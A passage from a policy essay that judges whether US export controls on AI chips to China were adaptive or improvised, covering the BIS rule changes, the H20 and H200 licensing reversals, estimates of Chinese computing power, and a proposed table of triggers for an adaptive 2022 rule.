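The evidence for adaptation starts with the gaps that BIS closed. After Nvidia slowed the links between its chips, BIS stopped relying on link speed. When Chinese companies bought memory to build their own AI chips, BIS controlled memory. It tightened the checks on factories after Huawei obtained dies from TSMC, and restricted rentals when Chinese companies rented chips abroad. Each rule kept most of the previous one, and TPP has served as a common measure throughout. BIS also answered the 43 public comments on the 2022 rule at length and simplified the calculations because companies had found them confusing.

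On this view, acting on evidence meant accepting the delays. Banning every chip that could conceivably be useful would have hurt American companies for no benefit. BIS also had some reason for secrecy, since buyers could use a published timetable to decide when to stockpile.

The opposing case rests on the reversals. In April 2025 Washington required a licence for the H20. It later promised to grant the licence, and in December it allowed sales of the far more powerful H200. No published evidence about Chinese AI explains this sequence. If the H20 was too dangerous in April, the H200 should not have been allowed in December. The November 2026 rule also shows signs of haste. Its text exempts data centres that run only commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, but its introduction says these data centres will need a licence after 90 days, according to Katten's *Commerce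 Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

BIS also now says that its 2023 rule always covered rentals in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Companies that relied on its earlier advice about cloud services may have broken the law without knowing it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS wants them to report themselves. Companies treated like this will trust the next official advice less, even if it is sound.

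Unpredictability costs companies money in other ways. SIA (2024), the American chipmakers' trade association, argues that overseas sales make up more than 80 per cent of US semiconductor sales and fund the research that keeps American technology ahead. SIA has an obvious interest, and China is only part of that 80 per cent, but a chipmaker planning products years ahead needs some idea of what it will be allowed to sell. Suppliers must now also check their customers' customers. If a data centre will not supply the information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows about the prohibited use.

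Allies face similar uncertainty. Poland spent four months preparing for a quota that never took effect. Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the November rule, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved. The United Arab Emirates was in the same middle group as Israel in January 2025 but now has a presumption of approval for most licences. A government that sees such changes may buy some Chinese chips as insurance.

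US chip export policy looks most like adaptation until January 2025 and most like improvisation for the rest of that year. The November 2026 rule has elements of both, because it addresses a real gap with a measurable threshold, but BIS took three years to write it and a scandal influenced which week it came out. Even before January 2025, officials were reacting to workarounds without having said in advance which ones they would look for.

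### The effect on Chinese compute

Because of the controls, China gets much of its computing power through smuggling and overseas rentals, which are riskier or easier to cut off. Estimates of smuggling and rentals don't show how much computing power China would have had without the controls.

The licensing records indicate how much legal sales could have added to China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that was about a third of China's total, China had roughly two million. Each approved chip was at least as powerful as an H100, so delivering all of them would have raised the total by more than 40 per cent, adding more computing power than all the smuggled chips. The 3.4 million chips that companies requested would have multiplied the total by about 2.7.

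Export license applications may overstate Chinese demand for H200s, because applying takes little effort and sellers who expect BIS to approve only part of a request may ask for more than they need. After BIS approved the sales, Beijing's pressure on companies to use domestic chips helped keep deliveries low. The small number of H200s in China in 2026 is weak evidence that American controls worked, because Washington had agreed to let in far more.

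The policy failed more clearly in the year after the first rule, because Chinese companies could legally stockpile chips with the full computing power of the A100 and H100.

### An adaptive version of the 2022 rule

Officials could have published a page like this with the first rule. The triggers are invented, and each would need testing.

| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger | Prepared step |
|---|---|---|---|
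| Sellers cannot design around the limits | Chips offered to Chinese buyers | A data-centre chip crosses one limit but not the other | Remove the limit it avoids, within 60 days |
| Chinese companies cannot get the compute abroad | Chip imports and data-centre customers in nearby countries | Chinese customers use a tenth of the region's advanced chips | License large rentals |
| Chinese companies cannot build substitutes | Foreign dies and memory reaching Chinese chip designers | Orders exceed what their known products need | Control memory and check factory customers |
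| The controls slow China enough to justify their cost | Gap between American and Chinese models on private tests | Under six months in two rounds | Decide whether to tighten, narrow or trade the controls |

The first trigger would have been met in November 2022, because the A800 exceeded the limit on computing power but not the one on data exchange. A response within 60 days would have come in January 2023, before Nvidia launched the H800. DeepSeek could not then have legally bought the cluster it says it used for V3. Nvidia might have designed something like the H20 a year earlier, but the H20 was a much weaker chip for training. Limiting the trigger to data-centre chips would have excluded ordinary gaming cards.

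The second row does not depend on hindsight either, because BIS's earlier advice on cloud services shows that it knew about the gap. In 2022, BIS could have asked exporters for monthly reports on large foreign data centres, much as it now does for American-owned ones in five countries. Reports would have been less burdensome than a licence requirement and would have shown how quickly rentals were growing.

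The last row matters most for bargaining. An adaptive rule would also have included a private list of the controls Washington might trade, the least it would accept for each, and the controls it would keep whatever Beijing offered. Controls on the H20 might well have been among those it would trade. Officials could then have told Nvidia in 2023 that sales might end at short notice, and Congress could have judged the magnet deal against a standard set before the talks began.
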